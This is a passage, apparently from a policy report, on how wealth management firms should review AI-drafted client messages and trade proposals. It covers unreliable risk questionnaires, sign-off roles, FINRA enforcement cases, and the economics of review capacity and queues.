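These cases may be common. If a firm's clients resembled the households in the American survey, and the firm relied on one question asked two years ago, about 410 of every 1,000 clients would choose a different answer today. Most firms ask more than one question, which improves reliability. Averaging three equally reliable questions would raise it from 0.47 to 0.73, according to a standard formula that Bakshi and colleagues apply. Real questionnaires will probably gain less, because questions about investment knowledge and past holdings are not repeated measurements of the same attitude.

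Departure thresholds are still useful, because a trade that conflicts with the client's profile deserves a person's attention whether the trade or the profile is wrong. There is much weaker evidence that a proposal is safe to release unread because it matches the profile. Releasing a trade unread is reasonable when it returns the portfolio to a target the client has confirmed, but not when an AI tool has just derived the target from a form.

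### Asking, checking capacity and retesting

Each remedy addresses a different fault. Asking the client again can correct a wrong answer, separately checking how much she can afford to lose can stop advice that risks more than that, and retesting the AI tool can show how it uses its inputs.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the first of these in a scripted exchange with 200 of their households. The prompt showed each client's earlier risk answer and then a new answer one level away. In one version the client explained, when asked, that she had misunderstood the statements and her preference had not changed. In the other she said the change was deliberate. Good advice should change only in the second case.

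| What the model received | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and a warning that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The new answer, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning roughly halved both movements, because it gave the model no way to tell a slip from a change of mind. With the question, every model could distinguish the two almost completely. The question worked about as well when the researchers put it and the reply into a single prompt, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

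This was a best case because the researchers wrote the replies to be unambiguous, supplied the question and decided which answers were mistakes. Real clients say things like "I suppose I could take a bit more risk, what do you think?" They may also answer differently the week after a crash. The fall from 33.5 to 1.9 points shows how much a clear answer helps, but not how often clients give one. A firm that already tracks returning clients could find out by running the same test with real replies.

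The firm should show the client the old and new answers side by side and ask which one holds and why. Asking whether the client is happy with the proposed portfolio would be a poor substitute, because approval is weak evidence that the profile behind the proposal is right. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study with 64 participants, AI advisers often matched human ones at drawing out people's preferences, but the participants were insensitive to the quality of the advice they then received.

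Asking every client about every proposal would be tiresome and produce more noisy answers. It makes sense to ask a client when her new answer differs from her last one or conflicts with her circumstances, and the resulting change in target would be wider than her permitted range. The trade waits until she replies.

The firm also needs to work out what she can afford, which even a clear reply does not establish. It can use her withdrawals, other income and time horizon, but not her risk answer, to calculate a ceiling on shares, then apply the lower of that ceiling and the target her tolerance implies. If her ceiling is 50 percent, the mistaken tick has no effect, because the firm would cut a recommendation of 75 percent to 50. Ordinary software can do this, so it doesn't matter that language models give income too little weight.

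The ceiling only protects clients from taking too much risk. A 35-year-old who ticks "no risk" by mistake may end up with almost nothing in shares, and a limit on losses won't catch the error. In the audit, changes to or from the most cautious answer were especially common among less wealthy households. A firm could add a prompt for review when the recommended risk is far below what the client can bear and her goal requires, and then ask her about it rather than raise it itself.

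To test whether a tool overreacts to the risk answer, a firm can take clients who have completed the risk questionnaire twice and run each profile with both answers, leaving everything else unchanged. It can then compare the change in the recommendation with the change from repeating the same prompt. This is a better test than the one often used by firms that already validate their models, which checks that invented clients with a higher stated risk tolerance are given more shares. A tool that overreacts would easily pass that check. The firm can then hold the risk answer fixed and change only income or retirement date. If the recommendation barely changes, the tool is not accounting for the client's capacity to bear losses.

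The tests are cheap to run. The main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98 in fees, and the clarifying-question test cost another $64. The firm should repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model, because a fix that works on one model may do little for another. For example, the warning about unreliable answers cut Mistral Large 4's average movement from 18.1 to 9.4 points, but GPT-6.1 Sol's only from 15.6 to 14.2.

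## Who should sign off

When a client's new answer to a risk question looks like a mistake, someone has to ask her about it, and someone has to hold the trade until she replies. The rules reserve some approvals for a principal or another designated supervisor but leave the firm to assign most of these jobs. FINRA's *GenAI*, a page on trends in the technology, suggests that firms consider where to put human oversight of AI agents, but it doesn't name a role.

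### Three decisions behind one signature

People use "sign-off" for three decisions. The first, fit, is whether the content is right for this client. The second, compliance, is whether it meets the rules on wording, disclosure and supervision. The third, authority, applies only to trades and is whether the person who owns the money, or holds a mandate over it, agrees to the trade.

For the reassurance email to the 62-year-old, her adviser is the best judge of fit, which here means whether "you need not act" is right for someone two years from retirement and whether the email answers her question. Compliance mostly means spotting a promise or a hidden recommendation to buy, which a trained adviser can usually do. There is no trade to authorise, so one signature is enough. If the draft also suggests adding to shares, the adviser should remove that sentence or send the email to a principal.

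The 75/25 proposal, which breaches both the client's permitted range and her loss limit, needs all three decisions. Her adviser must decide whether anything in her life justifies a higher limit. A principal then checks compliance, including whether any change to her profile came before the proposal. The client should authorise the trade only after both reviews. If she agrees first, the adviser and the principal will be reviewing a trade she already expects, and stopping it will mean disappointing her.

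A single "approve" button doesn't show which decision each person made. The adviser may click it because the trade suits the client, assuming the principal will check the loss limit, while the principal may click it because the disclosures are in order, assuming the adviser already checked the limit. Firms can avoid this by having each signer confirm a specific statement, such as "I asked the client on Tuesday, and her loss limit is still 25 percent." It is harder to approve that statement without checking, because it is plainly false if the conversation never happened.

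### What each candidate can judge

| Candidate | What they know | What they can judge | Their incentive | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's adviser | Her plans, family and past reactions | Fit | Keeping her as a client, and sometimes earning money on the trade | The recommendation |
| Principal or branch supervisor | The rules, the client's file and the adviser's record | Compliance, and patterns in the adviser's decisions | Avoiding discipline, though branch revenue may affect their pay | Reasonable supervision of the adviser |
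| Compliance officer | The rules, and past faults across the firm | Compliance, especially wording and disclosure | Avoiding violations, with little reward for a good trade | The firm's procedures, and supervision if the firm assigns it |
| Portfolio manager or investment committee | Markets, funds and the firm's standard mixes | Whether a mix is sound for a type of client | Investment results, and defending their own view | The standard mixes, and trades they direct |
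| Client | Her spending, worries and intentions | Whether she wants the trade | Protecting her own money | Giving accurate information; she also bears the loss |

When an investment committee adopts 75/25 as the firm's growth mix, it decides that the mix is sensible for some clients. It can't decide whether the mix suits a particular client, because it hasn't looked at that client's loss limit. The committee is better suited to sign off on the tool's assumptions, such as expected returns and the loss scenario. A mistake in those would affect every client, and an adviser reading one proposal would be unlikely to notice it.

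Compliance officers have a different weakness, an incentive to be too cautious. They may have to explain a bad trade to an examiner if they approve it, but they may never hear about a good trade they blocked. Their caution is useful when they check messages for promises and projections, but it makes them a poor choice to decide whether a client whose shares have drifted to 68 percent of her portfolio should sell, because waiting feels safe to them and leaves her exposed to a fall in share prices.

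A second signature adds most when the second person has different information or interests from the adviser. A principal who reads the reassurance email without the client's message can check little beyond its tone and whether it makes promises. With the 75/25 proposal, she can look at the adviser's other clients. If this is the sixth client this month to move from 60 to 75 percent in shares after filling in a new risk form, she has reason to ask questions that the adviser has no incentive to raise. A colleague who shares the adviser's commission and sees the same information would add much less.

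### A signature that FINRA decided to drop

FINRA has recently judged it to be of little use for a principal at a brokerage to sign off on late share allocations. An advisory firm that wants to buy the same shares for many clients can send a brokerage one bulk order and then tell it how to divide the shares among the accounts. If the advisory firm waits to see how the price moves, it can give the winning trades to its favourite accounts, an abuse called cherry-picking. Rule 4515 therefore required a principal to approve allocations that arrived after the day of the trade.

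In a July 9 filing, FINRA (2026) proposed ending this requirement, partly because the principal has so little information. She first sees the split among accounts when it reaches her, has no benchmark for it, and must judge it in isolation, although cherry-picking usually shows up only over many trades. Suppose a fairly treated account should receive a winning trade half the time. If it received winners in 45 of 60 trades, the probability of luck alone producing at least that many would be about 1 in 15,000, but the principal can't see that pattern from one allocation.

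FINRA also argued that lateness is a poor sign of abuse, since the advisory firm may be waiting for a client's approval or opening a new account. Principals don't have to approve allocations that arrive on time. In market data for the year to October 2025, only about 1.5 percent of allocations by number, and 3.5 percent by value, came after the trade date. Pausing the late ones for approval interrupts automated processing, and most trades must now settle by the next business day. FINRA considered letting the principal approve them afterwards, but rejected the idea because an objection could force the brokerage to reverse a trade at significant cost.

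The SEC has approved the change, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026), which left the effective date for a later notice.

FINRA's case has gaps. It gives no count of the abuses that principals caught or missed, and its market data don't separate bulk orders from other allocations. The remaining safeguards include the advisory firm's fiduciary duty, SEC examinations, and a ban on brokerages knowingly helping with an improper allocation. But the routine monitoring that FINRA cites mainly measures whether allocations arrive on time, which by FINRA's own argument is a poor indicator of cherry-picking.

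Only some of this reasoning applies to AI drafts. A principal who receives 300 personal emails without the clients' messages has little to check them against, much as with a late allocation. She can check the 75/25 proposal against the client's target, range and loss limit, so her signature can do some good. She still couldn't tell from one proposal that an adviser keeps nudging clients' risk answers upwards. To spot that pattern, an hour each quarter with a list of everything he has approved would be more useful than another approval screen.

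### Whose qualifications count when an AI writes

One of FINRA's factors is the preparer's qualifications. For AI-written messages, ICFDT, the credentials body, wants FINRA to apply this factor to the reviewer of record, the named person who validated the text or supervised its validation. It argues that authorship is spread across a model, a prompt, a template and a validation step, so the person who signed off is the only one a firm can meaningfully assess. It expects that, without guidance, firms will apply the factor to "whoever pressed the button".

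ICFDT also proposes a test for the reviewer's qualifications. A firm could give more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm at the time of review and can withdraw, such as FINRA registration. A reviewer's claim of twenty years' experience with retirees would not, by itself, justify lighter review. The test would favour ICFDT's own credentials, but it is a reasonable way to exclude empty claims. It can't show that a reviewer is competent at the task in hand, since a registered principal may know very little about tax.

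The harder problem with the reviewer-of-record approach is that it is circular. The reviewer's qualifications help determine whether a message needs approval, so the firm has to know who will review the message before it decides whether anyone will. The approach could also weaken review. Suppose an inexperienced assistant generates 400 emails and the firm lists a highly qualified principal as the reviewer. Her qualifications would lower the risk score, so the emails would get less of her attention.

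In its notice, FINRA suggests that firms writing procedures for AI-generated messages consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool. These people oversee the tool even when nobody reads a particular message, but testing the tool doesn't teach them anything about the client who later receives that message.

Supporters of system control would rely less on the preparer's qualifications. *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, a comment letter by a model-risk practitioner, takes this position. Arroyave wants a named person to answer for AI tools that do the reviewing, and warns that such tools could fail unnoticed while the firm satisfies the rule on paper.

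These proposals are more compatible than their supporters suggest. A firm can consider the qualifications of the people who tested the tool when deciding which types of message may go out without review, and the reviewers' qualifications when deciding who may approve the rest. A badly framed prompt can spoil a whole batch, so drafts should get more review when the assistant who typed the prompt is inexperienced.

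### Advisers who earn money on the trade

Suppose the adviser earns a 1 percent commission on purchases. He would earn $1,200 on the $120,000 of shares in the 75/25 proposal, and nothing if the client left the portfolio alone. An AI-written rationale can disguise this conflict by making the trade look like the software's idea. An adviser who charges a percentage of assets earns the same on either mix, but he has a reason to like reassuring emails, because he loses income if a frightened client moves her savings elsewhere.

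The adviser may also control the client profile that the firm uses to test his advice. The National Law Review alert, which draws on two decades of internal reviews at brokerages, reports that employees who act on their own unsound strategies can also have problems in how they completed clients' profile paperwork. An adviser who wants the 75/25 trade can make it pass by recording a higher loss limit. The firm should therefore not let the same person change a client's profile and give the only approval for a trade that depends on the change.

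The second signer should have no share in the commission either, which may rule out a branch manager whose bonus depends on the branch's revenue. FINRA traces the rule on late allocations to *SEC v. Gruttadauria*, a case about the misappropriation of customer funds. The wrongdoer, Frank Gruttadauria, managed his firm's Cleveland branch, so a rule that sent every approval to the branch manager would have let him approve his own trades.

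### One person with two jobs

In a small firm, the adviser may also be the owner and the compliance officer. If he approves a draft as both adviser and compliance officer, the firm has two approvals from one person. FINRA generally bars supervisors at brokerages from supervising their own activities. It makes an exception where a firm is too small to arrange anything else, but the firm must document why it needs the exception and how its supervision still works.

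Such a firm can bring in an outside reviewer for the decisions where a second opinion matters most. A compliance consultant could approve changes to target allocations before the trade and read a random sample of emails each month. An owner who picks the sample himself may leave out the awkward ones. The firm could also ask its software vendor to enforce the range and loss limits and to require the consultant's agreement before anyone changes them. These measures cost money, and a firm with 60 clients may reasonably decide to use AI for meeting notes but not for trade proposals.

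### Consent without understanding

A client can authorise a trade without understanding it. If the 75/25 email says the new mix offers "greater long-term growth potential" and ends with an approve button, her click shows that she trusts her adviser, but it is poor evidence that she has accepted a higher loss limit. Her consent also doesn't make unsuitable advice suitable, because the firm's duty covers what it recommends as well as what she accepts.

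FINRA has guidance for a related case, in which a firm treats clients' silence as agreement to a bulk transfer of accounts. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Notice 26-03*, the firm's letter must explain in plain English why the transfer is happening and how it affects the account, normally with at least 30 days' notice. Since April 1, 2026, firms no longer have to submit these letters to FINRA first, so they alone are responsible for the content. The guidance doesn't cover trades, but it would be odd to explain an account transfer more clearly than a trade that changes how much the client could lose.

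A clear explanation of the 75/25 proposal would be: "In the bad year we plan for, you could lose about $220,000. You told us that losing more than $200,000 would force you to change your plans." The adviser can then ask her what she would do if that happened. If she says she would willingly postpone retirement, the firm has grounds to revisit her profile. If she says she hadn't realised it could fall that far, the adviser should withdraw the proposal, even if she has already clicked approve.

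### How junior staff learn to judge

Firms need people who can recognise a bad draft, and many of them learned by writing bad drafts that a senior colleague corrected. If the tool writes the first version, a trainee may only ever see finished text, a worry Neely also raised about Arca's agents. In ten years, some of those trainees will be the principals whose approval the firm relies on.

This is plausible but hard to test, because the damage would take years to appear. Trainees might also learn faster from reading a hundred good drafts than from writing ten poor ones. An easy precaution is to have them decide some real cases before they see either the tool's output or the senior reviewer's decision. For the 75/25 client, a trainee would get the file and write down whether she needs a trade. She doesn't, since her portfolio is already on target. A trainee who proposes 65 percent learns something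 she would not have learned by approving a finished proposal. The firm should also keep trainees' names off the approval record until their decisions are regularly as good as those of senior reviewers.

### Who has been held responsible

Wealthfront, Betterment and Wahed had to pay in the SEC's cases over their automated services. The law firm Baker Donelson expects the same approach to language models and warns that "The AI did it" will not be a defense. It reads FINRA's guidance as requiring a firm that uses generative AI in supervision to have procedures covering both the model's reliability and its results, so someone has to be responsible for the tool.

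Individual supervisors are liable on narrower grounds. US securities law lets the SEC discipline a supervisor who fails reasonably to supervise someone who breaks the law. She has a defence if the firm had procedures that should have prevented and detected the violation, and she carried out her part with no reason to think others were ignoring theirs. A principal is not liable just because an email she approved turns out to be misleading. She is much more likely to be liable if the procedures required her to read it and the log shows she approved 300 emails in ten minutes.

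In April 1991, four senior executives at Salomon Brothers learned that the head of the firm's government bond desk had submitted a false bid in a Treasury auction. For months, none of them investigated him properly or restricted his trading. The SEC concluded in 1992 that each had left the job to someone else. It imposed penalties of $100,000 on the chairman, John Gutfreund, $75,000 on the president, Thomas Strauss, and $50,000 on a vice chairman, John Meriwether, who all settled. People who approve AI proposals could fail in the same way if none of them knows who is supposed to stop a bad one.

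The fourth executive was Salomon's chief legal officer. The SEC did not charge him, but it used the case to warn that legal and compliance officers can become supervisors when they take part in management's response to misconduct. How far that principle extends is still unclear. In 2010, an SEC judge found that Theodore Urban, general counsel of the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts, had been a rogue broker's supervisor but had acted reasonably. The commissioners split evenly on the case in 2012 and dismissed it.

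Most disputes between US brokerages and their clients end up in arbitration. Arbitration awards are less useful for showing whose sign-off mattered, because FINRA's arbitrators generally don't have to explain an award unless the parties jointly ask them to.

FINRA said in 2022 that it would charge a chief compliance officer under its supervision rule only if the firm had given that officer supervisory responsibilities and the officer had failed to carry them out reasonably. A firm that makes its compliance officer the required approver of AI drafts has probably assigned such a responsibility, whether or not it meant to. If the firm only wants the officer's expert opinion on the wording, it should record that opinion as advice to the principal, who then decides and signs.

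## How much review buys how much protection

Whoever signs off, reviewers have a limited number of hours, and the firm has to decide where to spend them. It can compare its options by sorting messages into tiers, estimating the harm each tier would do if nobody read it, and subtracting the harm that reviewers would stop:

remaining harm = sum over tiers of items × error rate × harm per error × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)

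The error rate is the share of items with a fault. The harm per error is how much an average fault hurts the client if it gets through. To stop a fault, a reviewer must read the item and catch the fault, so the formula multiplies the share of items read by the share of faults caught in them. If people read half of a tier and catch 60 percent of the faults in what they read, they stop 30 percent of the harm.

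### A day at an invented firm

Suppose a firm's AI tools draft 6,000 client messages a day. All the figures for this firm are invented.

| Tier | Items a day | Error rate | Harm per error | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as appointment reminders | 5,000 | 0.5 percent | $50 | $1,250 |
| Personal, such as a reply to a worried client | 900 | 2 percent | $500 | $9,000 |
| With a recommendation | 100 | 5 percent | $5,000 | $25,000 |

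With no review at all, the expected harm is $35,250 a day, and 71 percent of it comes from the 100 messages with recommendations.

Reading all 6,000 messages for two minutes each takes 200 hours. If reviewers catch 40 percent of the faults at that speed, $21,150 of harm remains. The firm could instead release the routine messages unread and spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 messages in the upper two tiers, which takes 100 hours. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the faults at that slower speed, $10,200 of harm remains in those tiers. The routine tier adds $1,250, for a total of $11,450, so the firm prevents more harm in half the time.

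The harm prevented by an hour of review depends heavily on what the firm reviews. Reviewing the recommendations takes ten hours and prevents $17,500 of harm, or $1,750 an hour. Reviewing personal messages takes 90 hours and prevents $70 an hour. If the firm reads everything, it also spends 167 hours reviewing routine messages, which prevents about $3 an hour.

The burden of review depends on who does it. If 300 advisers each read their own clients' messages, 100 hours of daily review takes each adviser 20 minutes, and reading every message takes only 40 minutes. A central team would need about 15 full-time reviewers to cover the same 100 hours.

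The comparison depends mainly on the two detection rates. Reviewers probably catch fewer faults when they have more to read, but nobody seems to have measured how many advisers catch at two minutes and at six. If they caught 70 percent at either speed, reading everything would leave $10,575 and be slightly safer than routing. The two schemes are equally safe when reviewers who read everything catch 67.5 percent of the faults.

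The choice between reading everything and routing depends much less on the harm from routine messages. Reading everything at 40 percent detection would do as well as routing only if a faulty routine message cost the client $1,020 on average, about twenty times the assumed $50.

Enforcement cases offer a rough check on the $5,000 for a bad recommendation. FINRA (2026) reports in its disciplinary actions for June 2026 that Ameriprise sold 114 customers exchanges of one annuity for another at an average extra cost of $8,718.86. At Cambridge Investment Research, 22 inappropriate exchanges cost customers $129,938.79 in surrender fees, or about $5,900 per exchange. These were costly insurance products, so an unsuitable switch between index funds might cost less.

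Averages can also hide rare, very large losses. The same list includes J.P. Morgan Securities, which has paid over $55 million to customers who complained about one representative's risky strategy. FINRA found that the firm had failed to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about his customers and had changed clients' recorded risk tolerances without first checking with them. All three firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. If one faulty recommendation in a thousand cost a client $5 million, the invented firm's average would double, and a firm that estimated harm from an ordinary year's complaints would miss that loss.

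### When a message lands in the wrong tier

Routing works only if the dangerous messages reach a reviewer. Suppose the sorting software mistakes a tenth of the recommendations for routine messages. Ten recommendations then go out unread each day, and the remaining harm rises from $11,450 to $13,200. Reading everything would leave the same harm if the detection rate were about 63 percent. Every further tenth that the software misroutes adds $1,750, so routing leaves less harm than the two-minute reading until the software misroutes about 55 percent of the recommendations.

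Real filters have missed a tenth of what they were meant to catch, and sometimes far more. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* describes a broker that searched more than 220,000 survey responses for complaints, using a word list built for consumer banking. The broker reported 2,423 complaints and missed over 1,600 others. The list had failed to flag more than 85 percent of those missed complaints, or roughly a third of all the complaints. If the invented firm misrouted a third of its recommendations, about $17,300 of harm would remain, still less than with the two-minute reading.

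Great Point Capital's case is worse. One of its representatives sent retail customers over a thousand misleading emails about private investments. According to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, the firm's system flagged 130 of them, and supervisors marked all 130 as compliant. A router that missed 87 percent of the recommendations would leave the invented firm with about $26,700 of harm, more than if it had read everything quickly. If its reviewers also passed every item they saw, the full $35,250 would remain. FINRA pursued these firms because their systems had failed, so the figures show how bad routing can get but are little guide to what is typical.

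Sometimes messages never enter the system that sorts them for review. TD Private Client Wealth often forgot to add new employees to its email review queue. About 43 percent of employees were missing from it, and some 3.5 million emails from 691 accounts went unreviewed between 2013 and 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Fines TD Private Client Wealth Over Email Failures* (2023). FINRA found that an automated system at IFP Securities, meant to flag fund transactions for review, produced no alerts from November 2022 to November 2025. The firm had no other check.

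When a filter flags nothing, there may be nothing to flag, or the filter may not be working. A firm can tell which by every morning sending the router a test message that it should always flag, and by comparing the list of accounts that can send messages with the list of accounts under review.

A wider filter would reduce misrouting but raise more false alarms. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour and each item takes six minutes, each false alarm wastes $10. Sending a reviewer one recommendation that would otherwise have been misrouted prevents $175 of expected harm (5 percent of $5,000, times the 70 percent detection rate). On these figures, the firm should accept up to 17 false alarms for each such recommendation.

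Firms may be tempted to reduce false positives without checking what their filters miss. When FINRA fined Raymond James $2 million in 2017, it found that the firm had focused on reducing false positives and had not periodically tested whether its email filter worked. The team reviewing flagged emails was also understaffed, even as email volume grew. Over nine years, millions of emails escaped meaningful review.

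A filter can also be too broad to separate risky messages from routine ones. The compliance consultancy Vigilant (2024) summarises a case in which a firm used its own name as a search term. The name appeared in almost every email, and the firm reviewed only 0.26 percent of its emails over about four years.

### Random samples and flagged samples

The compliance chief at Wilson-Davis, a brokerage, alternated weekly between reading 100 emails that the vendor had picked at random and reading emails that contained any of 24 suspicious terms, according to BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth*. FINRA considered the number he reviewed unreasonable for the firm's email volume, but using both kinds of sample was sensible because they serve different purposes.

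Reviewing messages flagged by a filter helps the firm find faults. If 30 of 100 flagged messages are faulty, the filter is useful, but the firm can't conclude that 30 percent of all its messages are faulty or that the unflagged ones are fine. To estimate the overall error rate, it needs a sample in which every message had the same chance of selection.

The rule for clean test drafts also applies to live messages. If reviewers check a random sample of 300 messages and find no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, because at a 1 percent error rate only about one such sample in 20 would be clean. With 5,000 routine messages a day, that could still mean up to about 50 faulty ones a day.

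The invented firm sends 25 faulty routine messages a day, but a random sample of 300 messages would contain none of them on about 22 percent of days. A compliance chief who stopped sampling after the first clean day could therefore miss the problem.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every fault in the sample. If she catches 70 percent, a clean result only shows that the error rate is below about 1.4 percent, or 71 messages a day. The firm's most careful reviewers should therefore read the sample, with more time per message than in everyday review. At six minutes each, 300 messages take 30 hours, so most firms would spread them over a week or more.

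The same sample also tests whether the router is keeping recommendations out of the routine messages. If ten recommendations a day end up there, a random sample of 300 has a 46 percent chance of including at least one. Over five days of sampling, the chance is about 95 percent. The reader only has to notice that a message contains a recommendation and doesn't have to judge whether it is a good one.

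The precision of a random sample depends much more on the number of messages than on the percentage sampled. A random 0.26 percent of a million emails would be 2,600, enough to estimate an error rate quite precisely. The 593 brokerages that filed communications with FINRA from 2023 to 2025 averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight. If a firm with eight filings found no errors in any of them, it could only say that its error rate was probably below 31 percent. A firm with so few messages learns little from sampling and can easily read them all.

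### One bad prompt

An error rate of 0.5 percent could mean 25 faulty routine messages every day. It could also mean that all 5,000 are wrong on one day in 200, because someone put last quarter's figures in the prompt. The average harm is $1,250 a day either way, but in the second case all $250,000 of it occurs on a single day.

Errors that share a cause are common in automated mail. FINRA (2026) fined Oppenheimer $250,000 over an estimated 150,000 account statements with inaccurate and misleading information about one type of mortgage security. Jamie Hoyle, in *Managing the AI Content Explosion in Financial Services*, gives the example of a wrong performance figure that an AI tool copies into 40 client emails and that marketing material later repeats. Hoyle runs product development at a company that sells surveillance software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but errors can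 spread this way.

A fault in every message is easy to find if someone looks before the whole batch goes out. The firm could release the first 200 messages, have someone read ten of them, and hold the other 4,800 until she has finished. If she spots the fault, it costs $10,000 instead of $250,000. Reading the ten before releasing any would be better. But if she doesn't know the correct figure, she will miss the fault in all ten, because readings by one person aren't independent checks. Someone should therefore check the shared figures against the firm's records.

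Faults that affect one small group of clients, such as wrong tax wording in messages to 50 clients with joint trusts, are harder to find. A random sample of ten from the 5,000 messages would have a 90% chance of missing all 50, while a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance.

A sample in which reviewers found no errors is also weaker evidence when many of its messages share a prompt or model version. If 300 error-free messages came from three prompts, the firm has good evidence about those prompts but almost none about a new one. The firm should therefore count how many different prompts and model versions its sample covers.

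### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states that proper review is possible only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, a backlog grows or reviewers read faster. To show the effect of faster reading, the paper cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

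The largest study of this in AI-drafted work comes from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

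The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of changes, which fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled the number of approvals she gave without comment. AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

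He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure misses many defects. The automated reviewers that took over may have caught enough defects, or the human comments may have mattered less than people assumed. The result is weak support for reducing review of client messages, because it comes from one company whose developers can usually undo a bad change, while an adviser can't unsend an email.

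The clearest example in finance of an overwhelmed review team involves alerts about possible market manipulation, not client messages. Velocity Clearing closed more than 147,000 of nearly 150,000 alerts without investigation, about a third of them on the day they appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* (2025). For part of the period, one person with other duties handled all the alerts. Better detection software is of little use without people to review its alerts. The firm then bought a new system, which generated about 15.2 million alerts, and 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025.

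A review backlog can itself lead to a fine. FINRA (2026) fined Barclays Capital $325,000 for poor supervision of employees' outside brokerage accounts, after pandemic office closures and a reorganisation left a substantial backlog of unreviewed or missing statements.

A review team that is always busy looks efficient, but it has no spare time for the days when clients most need a careful reply. The invented firm shows how quickly a backlog can build. Its 15 reviewers each have seven hours a day, which gives the team 105 hours to do 100 hours of work. Then the market falls, and for one day the tool drafts 3,000 personal messages instead of 900. Reviewing these and the 100 recommendations would take 310 hours, so 205 hours of work is left over. With only five spare hours a day, the team needs 41 working days to catch up, even if volume returns to normal the next morning. Three more reviewers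 would cut that to about seven days.

### What a reviewer's minute is worth

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a formula for the rational response to such a queue. It is a mathematical model with no data from real reviewers. A reviewer glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to be wrong, and checks it properly only above a review threshold:

threshold = value of a minute of reviewer time / (review effectiveness × harm per error)

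Effectiveness is the rate per minute at which checking removes the remaining risk. A rate of 0.2 fits the assumption that six minutes of checking catch 70 percent of faults. If a reviewer's minute is worth $1.67 ($100 an hour), a message with a recommendation is worth checking if its chance of error is above $1.67 / (0.2 × $5,000), or about 0.17 percent. The threshold is 1.7 percent for a personal message and 17 percent for a routine one. The invented error rates are 5 percent for recommendations, which is well above their threshold, 2 percent for personal messages, which is just above theirs, and 0.5 percent for routine messages, which is far below theirs.

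Now suppose the market falls and the queue doubles the value of a minute, because every check delays more clients. The threshold for personal messages rises to 3.3 percent, so the reviewer no longer checks an average one. Bartolucci and Vivo note that this happens just when errors may be more frequent. In their account, the reviewer is responding sensibly to a queue that somebody else created, rather than being careless or biased, and the firm has to fix it with more capacity or fewer drafts.

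On these figures, the formula also gives a best checking time of 17 minutes for a recommendation and about one minute for a personal message, so six minutes for both is a poor split. The 17 minutes shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that reviewers will keep finding faults the longer they read, but some faults don't show in the text.

Errors that escape review also add work, because they come back to the same team as complaints and corrections. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking the draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of drafts come back needing lengthy corrections, which raises the average to 51 minutes. That is still less than an hour, but a few very long tasks delay every client behind them, so clients wait longer with AI unless the manual team would have been busy more than about 76 percent of the time.

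### The cost of waiting

The harm formula leaves out delay. Suppose that holding a personal message for a day costs the client $10 on average, because one client in a hundred panics, sells and loses $1,000. Holding 900 messages for a day then costs clients $9,000, while reviewing them prevents only $6,300 in harm, so a day-long check does more harm than good. Review breaks even when delay costs $7 a message. A one-hour check would probably be worthwhile, which is a reason to set a time limit along with every review threshold.

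Review queues can delay communications for weeks. FINRA staff took an average of 40 business days in 2023, and 17 in 2025, to review communications that firms had filed before use. A firm that wants to publish certain fund comparisons must wait for that review. FINRA now proposes to let firms publish them before the review, and it counts ending the delay as a benefit.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed control framework for AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone could still easily undo the agent's action. If the wait is longer, human review doesn't work, and the system should refuse the action by default. Refusing by default suits a proposal to take more risk, but not a sale that would bring a client's portfolio back within her permitted range, so firms need to reserve reviewer time for those sales.

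### What to measure

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and risk tier. Above it, the firm must slow the tools down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To know when it has reached that point, the firm tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. For a wealth manager, the useful measurements would be roughly these:

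| Quantity | How to measure it | What it helps to set |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each tier | Careful reading of a random sample | Which tiers can go out unread |
| Harm per error | Corrections, complaints and compensation, including rare large losses | Which tier gets reviewers first |
| Detection rate | Planted errors, at normal and peak load | Minutes per item and the daily limit |
| Misrouting rate | Recommendations found in a random sample of routine messages | How wide the filter should be |
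| False alarms | Share of flagged items that turn out to be fine | How wide the filter should be |
| Queue | Items arriving, minutes per item and age of the oldest item | Staffing, and when to slow the tool |

Planted errors cover only the mistakes the firm has thought of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also having people judge real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers decided under their normal load.

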